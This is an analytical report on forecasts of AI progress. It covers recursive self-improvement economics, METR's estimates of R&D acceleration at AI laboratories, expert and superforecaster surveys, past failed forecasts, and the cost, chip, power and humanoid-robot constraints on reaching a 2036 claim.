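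The time horizons suggest which kind of failure is more common. The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out in 2025 that if an agent runs the same risk of failing in every minute of a task, its 80% horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon. For Mythos Preview on METR's tasks, the ratio is a quarter, which is fairly close. On OpenAI's own research tasks, the ratio is about an eighth, going by the rough curve above. That suggests many failures there come from tasks the agents can't do, however short they are, and a second try at such a task is likely to fail too.

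### Can AI speed up its own development?

AI already writes much of the code and runs many of the experiments behind new models. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out the conditions under which this help would make progress keep getting faster even if developers added no more researchers or computing power.

Their condition uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. Acceleration sustains itself if

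*a* × *b* × *c* > 1,

where

- *a* is how much algorithms improve with more research effort;
- *b* is how much research effort grows with more capable AI;
- *c* is how much more capable AI becomes with better algorithms.

Better algorithms here means ways to train an equally good model with less computing power. A 1% improvement in algorithms can lead to better AI and more research, which improve the algorithms further. If that further improvement is more than 1%, the process sustains itself, and if it is less, the effect dies away.

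Cunningham and colleagues estimate that *a* is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate that *c* is about 6.5, using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score. *b* therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, so each extra ECI point has to raise research productivity by more than about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so it would have had to make Anthropic's research over 15% more productive than Opus 4.7 did.

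The best available estimate is that each point a model gains raises engineers' productivity by about 9%. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than a model from February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on productivity. Anthropic's engineers have since said that AI makes them four times as productive, which is about 9% a point, compounded. The true figure may be lower, because Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers exaggerate. But Cunningham and colleagues also think the gain per point has been rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

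At 9% a point, the product *a* × *b* × *c* is about 0.6. A gain of 10 units then leads to 6 more, then 3.6, and so on, for a total of 25. In this model, progress would eventually settle at 2.5 times the pace it would have without AI's help, and would go no faster unless developers also added people or computing power more quickly. Doubling the pace takes a product of only 0.5, so progress can double in speed without sustaining itself.

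*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a similar condition, using a reproduction number like the one used for epidemics. It adds that the number could pass 1 before anyone could see progress speed up.

An acceleration could also stop early or stay narrow. AI may improve one part of model training only until that part has little room left to improve, or until another part becomes the bottleneck. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect such short accelerations, which they call "growth spurts". They also think a narrow acceleration in coding, mathematics and other easily checked work is more likely in the near term than a broad one. A narrow acceleration would help much less with cooking or nursing.

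### What the laboratories' records show

Anthropic let METR examine its internal data from August to October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up, mostly by assisting researchers rather than working alone.

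The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR is confident the acceleration was not caused by faster growth in the computing power used for training. Other inputs, such as staff and computing power for experiments, could still explain it. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

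METR's estimate of the speedup falls to 1.4 times when it includes other developers' models, and ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic may have sped up partly by catching up with its rivals, as Naam believes.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't settle the matter. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster.

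Staff surveys give much higher figures. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model reported that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR treated this as very weak evidence. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and framing, and noted that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. Even an accurate answer would describe only one person's work, and a researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may still wait just as long for an experiment to finish.

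The blogger TheZvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, on a naive extrapolation from METR's report, full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away. METR found no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that finding. But a doubled pace doesn't show that self-improvement can sustain itself. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish takes METR to have concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

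OpenAI's figures show a much smaller acceleration. According to the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's internal version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, 17% faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured from late 2024. Naam's rule of thumb is that a five-point rise doubles the 80% horizon on METR's tasks, so the doubling time would shorten from 4.3 months to 3.7.

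OpenAI's use of AI has grown much faster than its models' scores. In October, its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, 62% more than in September. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models efficiently. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities, and in its September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), it warned that bottlenecks would probably keep overall progress from matching its measures of agents' work.

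One public experiment compares the cost of using AI agents with the cost of using people. Since 2024, volunteers have competed to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that each 1% gain in speed took them about 16 hours of work, worth about $2,500. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve an already fast version. The best two gained about 1% and 1.5%, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. AI was better value than people only on budgets of up to $3,300, and for most of the models that limit was close to zero. Such agents are useful for small improvements but would be an expensive way to replace a research team. Anthropic's latest internal models are newer than the ones tested and may do better.

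### Which observations would favour each model?

Trend extrapolation gives the most precise predictions. If the 80% horizon on METR's tasks doubles every four months, it should reach about 32 hours by April 2027, or about 15 hours at the slower pace of the full series. OpenAI's own research tasks would be a better test of dependable work. If the 80% horizon there rose from 17 minutes to more than two hours by October 2027, progress on real work would have caught up with the recent trend. A rise to less than half an hour would mean it hadn't.

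Bottleneck models would gain support if agents and robots passed 99% on single steps while their success on whole jobs barely improved. If employment records show that firms that have automated most of a job still keep people on the same step five years later, that step is probably the bottleneck. If success on whole jobs improves faster than expected from success on single steps, the machines are learning to recover from their mistakes, and the multiplication argument becomes much weaker.

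The most useful evidence of feedback would be faster progress at a laboratory whose staff, data and computing power were not growing faster than before. Cunningham and colleagues ask laboratories to publish what they spend on each of these, and suggest randomised trials of how much a more capable model adds to researchers' productivity. A productivity gain of more than 15% per ECI point, sustained over several models, would suggest that the feedback loop had become strong enough to sustain itself. But progress would also have to speed up outside software to matter for most of what people want, for example in how often robots succeed in unfamiliar homes.

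## What forecasters expect and how such forecasts have fared

Most of those observations will take at least another year to collect, but several groups have already asked AI researchers, experienced forecasters and the public when machines will match people. The central estimates range from 2028 to 2098, and much of that spread comes from the groups asking about different events.

### The main forecasts

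AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, has surveyed published AI researchers four times since 2016. It asks by what year there is an even chance that unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answer was 2061 in the 2016 survey and hardly changed until the 2023 survey, when it dropped to 2047. In the latest survey it was 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts published that survey in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024.

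AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations to people who had published at six leading conferences and journals in 2023. About 10% replied, and AI Impacts analysed 1,580 responses. Frontier AI companies have been publishing less in such venues, so their staff are probably under-represented. The answers are also two years old, and researchers might well give an earlier date now.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments. It set a high bar for AGI, which must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in April and May 2026, the median panellist saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050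 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Allowing for the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century, the experts' answers imply only about a 40% chance by 2050.

The same experts give an even chance that by 2030 AI will succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a person eight hours. Superforecasters put the date at 2028 and the public at 2037. The typical expert therefore expects AI to do most day-long software tasks about 20 years before it outperforms leading professionals in every desk job.

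Anyone can submit a forecast on the website Metaculus, which combines them. In July 2026, its list of AGI questions showed combined forecasts of August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first general AI system. The earlier date is for a single system that passes four tests, including holding a conversation that judges can't tell from a person's and playing an old video game. The later date requires a longer conversation test, high marks in many academic subjects, skilled programming, and a robot that can assemble a detailed model car from written instructions. A single success would be enough to meet either standard, so Metaculus users are forecasting the demonstrated stage.

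The AI Futures Project, a small research group, published a scenario called *AI 2027* in early 2025, in which AI overtakes human thinking in 2027. In February 2026 the group estimated that progress had run at about two-thirds of the pace it expected, and it moved the likely arrival of AGI to between 2029 and 2032, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). At that pace, progress expected to take just under three years would take a little over four, until about the middle of 2029, which roughly matches the early end of the new range.

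Some people at AI laboratories expect it sooner. Tao Lin, a researcher at Anthropic, personally forecasts AI as good as the best human experts in almost every field by about the end of 2027, according to The Free Press Journal's *'All Humans Will Be Permanently Unemployable'*. He thinks replacing physical labour will take longer, because companies first have to build better robots and then make billions of them.

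| Who forecast | When | Event | Central date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2098 |
| Expert panel | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if by 2100 |
| Superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2047, if by 2100 |
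| Metaculus users | July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus users | July 2026 | First general AI system, including the model car | October 2032 |
| Authors of *AI 2027* | February 2026 | AGI | 2029–2032 |

None of these events matches the claim, which is about most of what people want, but an older survey came closer. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom asked four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 when machines would be able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The median answers from 170 respondents were a 10% chance by 2022, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. Müller and Bostrom later thought they should perhaps have specified whether "most" meant most professions or the professions most people work in.

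### Why one survey gave both 2047 and 2116

AI Impacts also asks when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers, and the second row of the table shows the answers. In the 2023 survey the answer was 2116, 69 years after the date for every task. This gap is very odd, because if a surgeon's job consists of tasks, and machines do every task better than people, machines can do the surgeon's job.

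The two answers came from different people, because AI Impacts asks some participants about tasks and others about occupations. But it assigns participants to the questions at random, and the gap has appeared in every survey, so it must come from the questions and not from the people who answered them.

One possible explanation is that people think of adoption when they hear about occupations. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write that full automation of labour requires "economic deployment" as well as capability. But AI Impacts asked about machines that "could be built", and told respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption.

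Respondents may have thought about adoption anyway. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Software can now read many kinds of scan about as well as specialists, but hospitals still employ radiologists, who also advise other doctors, carry out procedures and take responsibility for doubtful cases. A researcher who remembers this might well give a later date for an occupation than for the tasks in it.

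Economic forecasters also distinguish between what AI can do and what changes as a result. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* describes a survey of 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public, which ended in February 2026. The working paper of the same name reports that the median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 but economic growth of only 2.5% a year, half a percentage point above the usual medium-run forecast. AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, because whether people use AI depends on more than what it can do.

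The order of the questions could also matter. Before asking about all occupations, AI Impacts asks about several in turn, including truck driver, surgeon and AI researcher. People who have just thought about surgeons may find it harder to believe that machines will soon do everything. The date for all occupations also depends on the last one to become automatable. If 20 difficult occupations each had an independent 50% chance of becoming automatable by 2047, there would be about a one-in-a-million chance that all 20 would be automatable by then. The chances are not independent, because an AI that could do one of these jobs could probably do many others. Someone who pictures a single general AI will therefore give an earlier date than someone who goes through the jobs one by one.

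The way AI Impacts combines the answers then widens the gap. It fits a curve to each respondent's estimates, averages the curves and reports the year in which the average reaches 50%. If 45% of respondents think that some occupation won't be automated for centuries, the average can't reach 50% until the other respondents put the probability at about 91%, which may be decades after they put it above 50%.

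Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. A war or a ban could delay automation, but respondents would have to think such events very likely for the missing assumption to account for 69 years.

According to Portfolio, AI Impacts says it does not know why the gap is so large. AI Impacts could test whether order matters by asking some people about all occupations without first naming any. Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports that the occupation question already drew much later dates in 2016. The gap has since narrowed from about 105 years in 2022 to 69 in 2023 and 56 in the latest survey.

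Neither date refutes the claim, because both are for when machines can perform all tasks or occupations, rather than most, and do so more cheaply than people. The price requirement alone could add decades. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that existing robots can perform three-quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, mostly in limited settings, but can compete with people on cost for only 0.3% of job tasks. If robot prices keep falling as they have in the past, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%.

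The dates at which researchers see a 10% chance are more useful for a 2036 deadline. In the 2023 survey these were 2027 for every task and 2037 for every occupation. A straight line from 10% in 2027 to 50% in 2047 gives a 28% chance that machines will do every task better and more cheaply by 2036. For occupations, the chance is just under 10%. Anyone who gives either answer should think the middle version of the claim more likely than that, because it requires less, but we can't tell from the surveys how much more likely. The experts gave very different answers for two descriptions of nearly the same achievement, so they don't seem to have a firm date in mind.

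### How far to trust each method

Sarma and colleagues reviewed the main ways of forecasting AGI. (Language models drafted most of the review, and RAND's researchers directed, checked and revised it.) Their most basic criticism, which applies to every method, is that hardly any of the forecasts have come due, so nobody can say which kind of forecaster is usually right. People who forecast AGI have not had the practice that weather forecasters get. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain finds out the next day whether it rained, and after a few hundred such forecasts we can check whether it rained about 70% of the time.

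Surveys are also sensitive to wording. Even with the same definition of AGI, phrasing the question differently can move the forecast date by 10 to 15 years. For example, researchers can ask for the year in which the chance of AGI reaches 50%, or for the chance that AGI will have arrived by a given year.

Some forecasters instead project how much computing power developers will use and estimate how much AGI would need. Sarma and colleagues think that such models start from good information, since trends in hardware and investment are fairly regular. But nobody can measure how much computing power AGI would need, and few outsiders have tested the models. Other forecasters extrapolate from benchmarks, but leading benchmarks often become too easy within two years, and test questions leak into training data.

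Prediction markets, in which people bet on an outcome and the odds serve as a forecast, work better with more bettors (Asterisk, *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?*, 2026), but many markets on AI have very few. On Manifold, where people bet with play money, a market on when AI would reach an 80% automation rate on the Remote Labor Index put 65% on 2027 (*In what year will Remote Labor Index automation rate reaches 80%?*). Only seven traders had bet, so a single trader could have moved that figure a long way.

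Sarma and colleagues report that surveys, markets and computing models have all moved towards earlier dates, and they consider this stronger evidence than a shift in any one of them. On Metaculus, the predicted wait for AGI fell from about 50 years to about five by 2025, even for questions that include a test with a robot. The agreement is less impressive because the methods are not independent. People who answer surveys, bet in markets and build models read the same news and look at the same METR charts, so if the charts mislead them, they will all be wrong.

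### Machines that should have arrived by now

The most famous failed forecast came from the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who wrote in 1965 that within 20 years machines would be capable of doing "any work a man can do". In 1958 he and Allen Newell had predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years. It took until 1997, almost four times as long, for a computer to beat the reigning champion in a match.

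Forecasts of household robots have fared no better. Bhamidipaty and colleagues collected published predictions of when household or general-purpose robots would arrive, and plotted them under the heading "Robotics is always about a decade away". In 1983 a Wall Street analyst told *Time* magazine that the real market for personal robots was ten years off. In 2005 a South Korean minister predicted a robot in every Korean household by 2020. Both were forecasting sales and use, which can fall short even when the technology exists. But no company was selling a robot that could do general housework at any price in 1993 or 2020, so they were also wrong about the technology.

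In 2002, the company that Brooks co-founded began selling a narrower kind of household robot, built for cleaning, and it has since put 55 million of them in people's homes. The analyst of 1983 was about nine years too early if a robot vacuum cleaner counts, and at least 33 years too early otherwise.

Musk's record of forecasting progress in robotics is poor. In April 2019 he said that more than a million Tesla cars would be working as robotaxis the next year. Brooks reports in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that in mid-2026 Tesla's taxis still had people driving them or following in another car.

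News reports often say that a new invention is five to ten years away. That is soon enough to interest readers and investors, but few people will check the forecast so long afterward. The phrase also tends to obscure which stage of development is being forecast. A researcher may mean that a prototype will work in five years, while the reader expects to be able to buy the finished product by then.

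The best check on this habit comes from medicine. In *Translation of Highly Promising Basic Science Research into Clinical Applications* (2003), Despina Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Evangelia Ntzani and John Ioannidis followed up 101 papers from leading journals between 1979 and 1983 that had claimed to point to a new treatment or means of prevention. After about 20 years, 27 of the findings had led to a randomised trial, five had led to a licensed product and only one was in wide use. This is better evidence than a list of embarrassing quotations, because the researchers chose the papers without regard to how they had turned out.

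### Brooks's dated predictions

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published predictions about self-driving cars, robots, AI and space travel, with dates up to 2050, and promised to score them every year. He dated most of them "no earlier than" a certain year, based on how far each idea had already got. He expected technology already sold at scale to improve fairly soon, and thought technology that nobody had shown in a laboratory was "a long, long way off".

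By mid-2026 he had graded every prediction dated before 2030, and 19 later ones remained. He was right to doubt that driverless taxis would spread quickly. He had said they would not operate in 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028, and in 2026 Waymo was aiming for ten. In 2018 some people took offence at his view that electric cars would not reach 30% of American car sales before 2027, but the share was below 8.5% in 2025.

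This record is less impressive than it looks. A prediction that something will happen no earlier than 2028 is correct if it happens in 2028, in 2090 or never. Such predictions fail only when Brooks is too pessimistic, so they can't show where he was too optimistic, as he admits he sometimes was, for instance about people reaching Mars. He also grades his own predictions, and settled seven of them before their dates.

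A stricter judge might take at least one point away from Brooks. In 2018 he said that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service before 2022, even one with fixed stops. Waymo opened its service to the public around Phoenix in October 2020. Brooks could reply that its first passengers were in the suburbs, or that people still help the cars remotely. But he counted services that rely on such help when he assessed the prediction about 50 cities.

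His remaining forecasts about robots bear directly on the claim:

| Robot | No earlier than |
|---|---|
| Gets around almost any American home: laboratory demonstration | 2026 |
| Gets around almost any American home: expensive product | 2030 |
| Gets around almost any American home: affordable product | 2035 |
| Helps elderly people wash, use the toilet and get out of bed | 2028 |
| Carries a parcel from the van to inside the front door, in regular use | 2028 |
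| Has dexterous hands that anyone can buy | 2030 |
| Seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | 2048 |

These dates are compatible with the middle version of the claim. They allow for an expensive robot that can find its way around most homes from 2030, and the claim doesn't require the robot to be affordable. But Brooks now thinks his dates for home robots were too early, because nobody has demonstrated one even in a laboratory. He says the "homes" in companies' films are sets with wide, clear walkways and nobody living in them.

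Brooks wrote this before September 2026, when Figure tested its robot in 30 real homes. Those trials are the best challenge to his view so far. But the robot attempted only three chores and often failed, so he could reasonably say the trials don't show that it can get around almost any home. Independent trials in occupied homes with stairs and clutter would settle the question.

Brooks had already made a bolder prediction in early 2025. *Five new technology predictions for the next decade* says that the dexterity of robots in use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036, and that walking humanoids will be unsafe to have near people unless engineers find new kinds of mechanism. If he is right, robots would be of little use for nursing, cooking or repairs. However, "pathetic" is hard to score, and Brooks will judge the prediction himself.

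### Forecasts that AI has beaten

Forecasts of AI scores on specific tests, by contrast, have often been too low. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best AI scores on four benchmarks a year later. The forecasters expected 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and the best model scored 50.3%. On a broad set of exam questions they expected 57.1%, and the result was 67.5%. They were too optimistic about one of the other two benchmarks, which tested whether a model could recognise images altered to fool it.

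In 2022, superforecasters asked by the Forecasting Research Institute gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. AI experts gave it an 8.6% chance. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached that standard in July 2025.

A new model also exceeded the forecasts of the institute's 2026 panel within weeks. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview, whose 80% horizon was about four hours on Naam's version of the chart.

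The market on the 2026 Remote Labor Index is a less clear case. In February, when the best score was about 4%, 20 traders in Manifold's *What will be the best Remote Labor Index score* had bet on the highest score by the end of the year. Their odds implied a median of about 30%. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%. The traders had expected a very large rise and underestimated it only somewhat, and they had given about a one-in-three chance to a score of 40% or more. The result isn't final, because the market's rules exclude systems that cost more to run than a person would charge for the work.

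Checking every question in a survey is a fairer test of forecasters than listing cases in which they underestimated software. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the combined forecasts that people made for 2025 were about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue, and too high on how much the public would care about AI.

At least one market for 2026 may prove too optimistic. In April, traders on Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* put the chance of a score of 170 or more at 73%. According to Epoch AI, GPT-6 Astra had the highest score in September, at 167. Later models may have passed 170, but the traders evidently expected scores to rise faster than they did up to September.

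### Do forecasts of software and robots err in opposite directions?

Robots appear to arrive later than forecast and software earlier, but the forecasts also differed in the kind of outcome predicted and the time span. Most of the software forecasts that proved too cautious were about scores on a defined test within a few years, while most of the robot forecasts that proved too hopeful were about products in ordinary homes and streets, often ten or more years ahead.

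Two cases suggest, though they are only two, that whether a forecast is too early or too late depends less on whether the machine has a body than on whether the forecast is about passing a test or doing a whole job in ordinary conditions. Hinton's forecast about radiologists concerned software in ordinary use, and people who took it to mean the end of the profession were too early, as people were with household robots. Holson's household challenges for humanoids were a defined test, and robots passed most of them far sooner than he expected, much as AI did with mathematics.

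Simon and Newell's chess forecast is an exception, because winning a match is a defined test and they were still 29 years too early. In 1965 the fastest computer was hundreds of thousands of times slower than a modern phone, and nobody was spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI. Simon's failure is therefore weak evidence that the same delay will happen again, though it is a good reason to distrust confident experts. Success on recent benchmarks is an equally uncertain guide to the next ten years, because it depended on growth in spending that may not last.

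The published record of past forecasts also contains too many optimists. People repeat Simon's prediction because it was bold and wrong, while somebody who thinks household robots are 60 years away seldom announces a date. Polls avoid this problem because they also record cautious views, and they show that AI experts as a group have been much less rash than the famous quotations suggest. Müller and Bostrom report that in a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists, those who expected adult human intelligence in computers to take 50 years or longer outnumbered those who expected it within 20 by more than two to one. At a conference in 2006, 41% of those polled thought machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said they never would.

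Müller and Bostrom also mention a common complaint that forecasts of human-level AI cluster around 25 years ahead, whenever one asks. In the AI Impacts surveys, though, the expected wait for machines that can do every task fell from 45 years in 2016 to 37 in 2022, 24 in 2023 and 18 in 2024, a drop of 27 years in only eight. Researchers could still be wrong, but they are changing their forecasts in response to events.

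The weak version of the claim is a forecast about test results, and recent forecasts of that kind have more often underestimated progress than overestimated it. The middle version requires robots that work dependably in ordinary homes and workplaces. Most people whose predicted dates for such robots have passed were too early, although robots are now improving faster than they were when those forecasts failed.

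## What would have to be true for the claim to hold

People who disagree about the claim often agree on most of the conditions it depends on and disagree on one, such as whether robots will learn to use their hands. Six conditions matter most, and the three versions of the claim depend on different ones.

| Condition | Weak (2031) | Middle (2036) | Strong (2036) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer work becomes dependable | No | Yes | Yes |
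| Robots gain general dexterity | No | Yes | Yes |
| Key discoveries arrive and pass trials | No | No | Yes |
| Costs fall below what people will pay | No | Indirectly | Indirectly |
| Investment, chips and power keep growing | Barely | Yes | Yes |
| Nobody stops development | Barely | Yes | Yes |

In tests, frontier models can do most kinds of computer work at least some of the time, but they seldom reach a 95% success rate. Robots have done a few chores in real homes, where Figure's robot completed 56% of its attempts, but they still handle small or fragile things badly. Trials in people take about nine years, so a cure that nobody has designed yet would have to succeed almost at the first attempt to arrive by 2036.

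The weak version hardly depends on the last two conditions because existing models are already close to meeting it. No version strictly requires costs to fall. But companies rarely spend years making a machine dependable if they expect no customers, and the abundance Musk and Gates describe does require cheap machines.

### Is AI getting cheaper?

The price of a fixed level of AI ability has fallen quickly. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the price of matching GPT-4 on a set of graduate-level science questions had dropped about 40-fold a year. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Meta told investors it expects to make its Muse model more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year.

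Customers, however, care about the price of a finished task. Newer models often use far more tokens per task because they reason at length, check their work and try again. For example, if tokens became 90% cheaper but an agent used 20 times as many, the task would cost twice as much.

Researchers disagree about which effect is larger. When METR introduced its time horizons in 2025, it found that more than 80% of successful attempts cost less than a tenth of what a person would have charged. Toby Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* uses METR's data to argue that the longest tasks agents can complete have been getting more expensive, and that some models cost nearly as much per hour of work as a person. Both could be right, because most successes are on short, cheap tasks, while a model working at the limit of its ability may use a huge number of tokens. Newer models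 have since replaced the ones in both analyses.

Even if Ord is right, his finding is a smaller problem for the claim than it first appears, because when the first success at a task is very expensive, later models can often repeat it for much less. At the rate Epoch AI measured, a task that cost $1,000 one year would cost $25 the next. That rate may not last, and Epoch AI measured it on question answering, which is simpler than the long projects Ord had in mind.

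Robot bodies are already fairly cheap. Unitree's G1 humanoid starts at $13,500, though hands with working fingers cost extra, and 1X rents out its home robot, NEO, for $499 a month, according to International Business Times' *The Top 10 Best Humanoid Robot Manufacturers in 2026* (2026). If a household values its time at $15 an hour, as in the laundry example, NEO has to save it about eight hours a week to be worth the $5,988 annual rent. That is a little over half of the 14 hours a week the average American spends on household activities. The main obstacle is that no robot can yet do eight hours of varied chores a week without help.

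### Money, chips and power

Developers have improved AI partly by using more computing power each year. Fitzgerald calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than $210 billion on capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They plan to spend $720–740 billion in 2026, mostly on data centres and the equipment inside them, and he thinks $1 trillion is likely in 2027.

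These companies have less and less cash to spare. Their combined free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, fell by 70% in a year to $62 billion, and in the latest quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. Bank of America estimates that the biggest data-centre companies could spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027 and run about $163 billion short, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. They can borrow the difference for a while, but the ratings firm Moody's has warned that such plans could "threaten credit quality", as The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending* reports.

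Spending can't keep growing at 84% a year for long. At that pace the four companies would spend about $15 trillion in 2031, roughly half of what the American economy now produces in a year. So either the growth in computing power will slow well before 2036 or chips will have to become much cheaper.

AI processors need fast memory chips to hold a model's numbers while it runs, and these chips are becoming much more expensive. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports that revenue from DRAM, the main type of working memory, rose by 369% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while shipments rose by only about 4%. The average price must therefore have risen to about four and a half times its earlier level.

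Some of the record spending therefore pays for higher prices, not more computing. Suppose memory used to make up a tenth of a data centre's cost (a made-up share). The price rise would make the same data centre 35% more expensive, and 84% more money would buy only 36% more equipment. Large customers with long contracts have probably escaped part of the increase.

SK Hynix, the world's second-largest maker of memory chips, thinks the memory shortage could last through 2030. *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that the company has already committed more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. Investors seem less sure that demand will hold up. The company's shares had lost just over half their value since the middle of the year, partly because of fears that spending on AI would slow.

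The supply of electricity may be harder to increase than the supply of chips. *A 'mismatch in timing'* (Arshad, 2026) reports a finding by the insurance broker Howden that power to American data centres has grown by an average of 19% a year since 2000, while the grid's capacity has grown by 2%. In 2025 data centres took about 5% of that capacity. To keep to that share until 2030 at current growth rates, they would have to get up to 58% of their power from outside the grid, which Howden considers unlikely.

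New electricity supply takes years to build. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie calculates that meeting projected demand would take 16.4 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity every year through 2035, about four times what companies added each year from 2023 to 2025, according to ITPro's *Data center industry faces ticking power time bomb*. New transmission lines are five to ten years away. American power and storage projects finished between 2018 and 2024 took a median of more than four years to go from requesting a grid connection to operating, according to TechTarget's *Power-constrained data architecture curbing AI ambitions*. Technology companies are trying to avoid the wait by building their own gas plants beside their data centres.

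These limits are more likely to delay data centres than to prevent them. Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh told Arshad that she expects 50% to 60% of projects to take longer than the one or two years developers are counting on. A data centre that opens in 2030 instead of 2028 is a serious problem for its investors, but it could still contribute for six years before the 2036 deadline.

The slowdown that the middle version could withstand depends on which trend is the better guide. At a 95% success rate, the time horizon on METR's tasks would have to double about 11 times to reach a working year. It would get there by the end of 2036 even if each doubling took 11 months, almost three times as long as recently. But if the slower trend on OpenAI's own research tasks is the better guide, AI would not be able to do work of that length dependably by the deadline, even without a cut in investment.

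### Could there be a billion humanoid robots by 2031?

In July 2026, Musk forecast that by mid-2031 the world could have "at least 100 million humanoid robots, but maybe a billion", according to News and Java's *Elon Musk drops 5-year prediction about AI and humanity*. Nobody knows exactly how many exist now. For the first half of 2026, Counterpoint Research counted just over 22,000 shipped worldwide and Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100, while a Chinese industry alliance claimed that Chinese companies alone had shipped more than 30,000, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). Liao (2026) reports in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* that the head of another Chinese industry body put the Chinese total above 40,000. Some of the difference may come from whether the counts include robots with a human-like top half on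 wheels, which Unitree says shouldn't count.

Counterpoint expects shipments of more than 50,000 for the whole of 2026, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot*. If production starts from 50,000 and grows by a factor *g* every year, the number of robots made from 2026 to the end of 2031 is

50,000 × (1 + *g* + *g*² + *g*³ + *g*⁴ + *g*⁵).

| Production each year, compared with the year before | Made in 2031 | Total made by the end of 2031 |
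|---|---:|---:|
| 1.7 times (Smart Analytics Global's forecast) | 0.7 million | 1.7 million |
| 3.1 times (Counterpoint's estimate for 2026) | 14 million | 21 million |
| 4.3 times | 77 million | 100 million |
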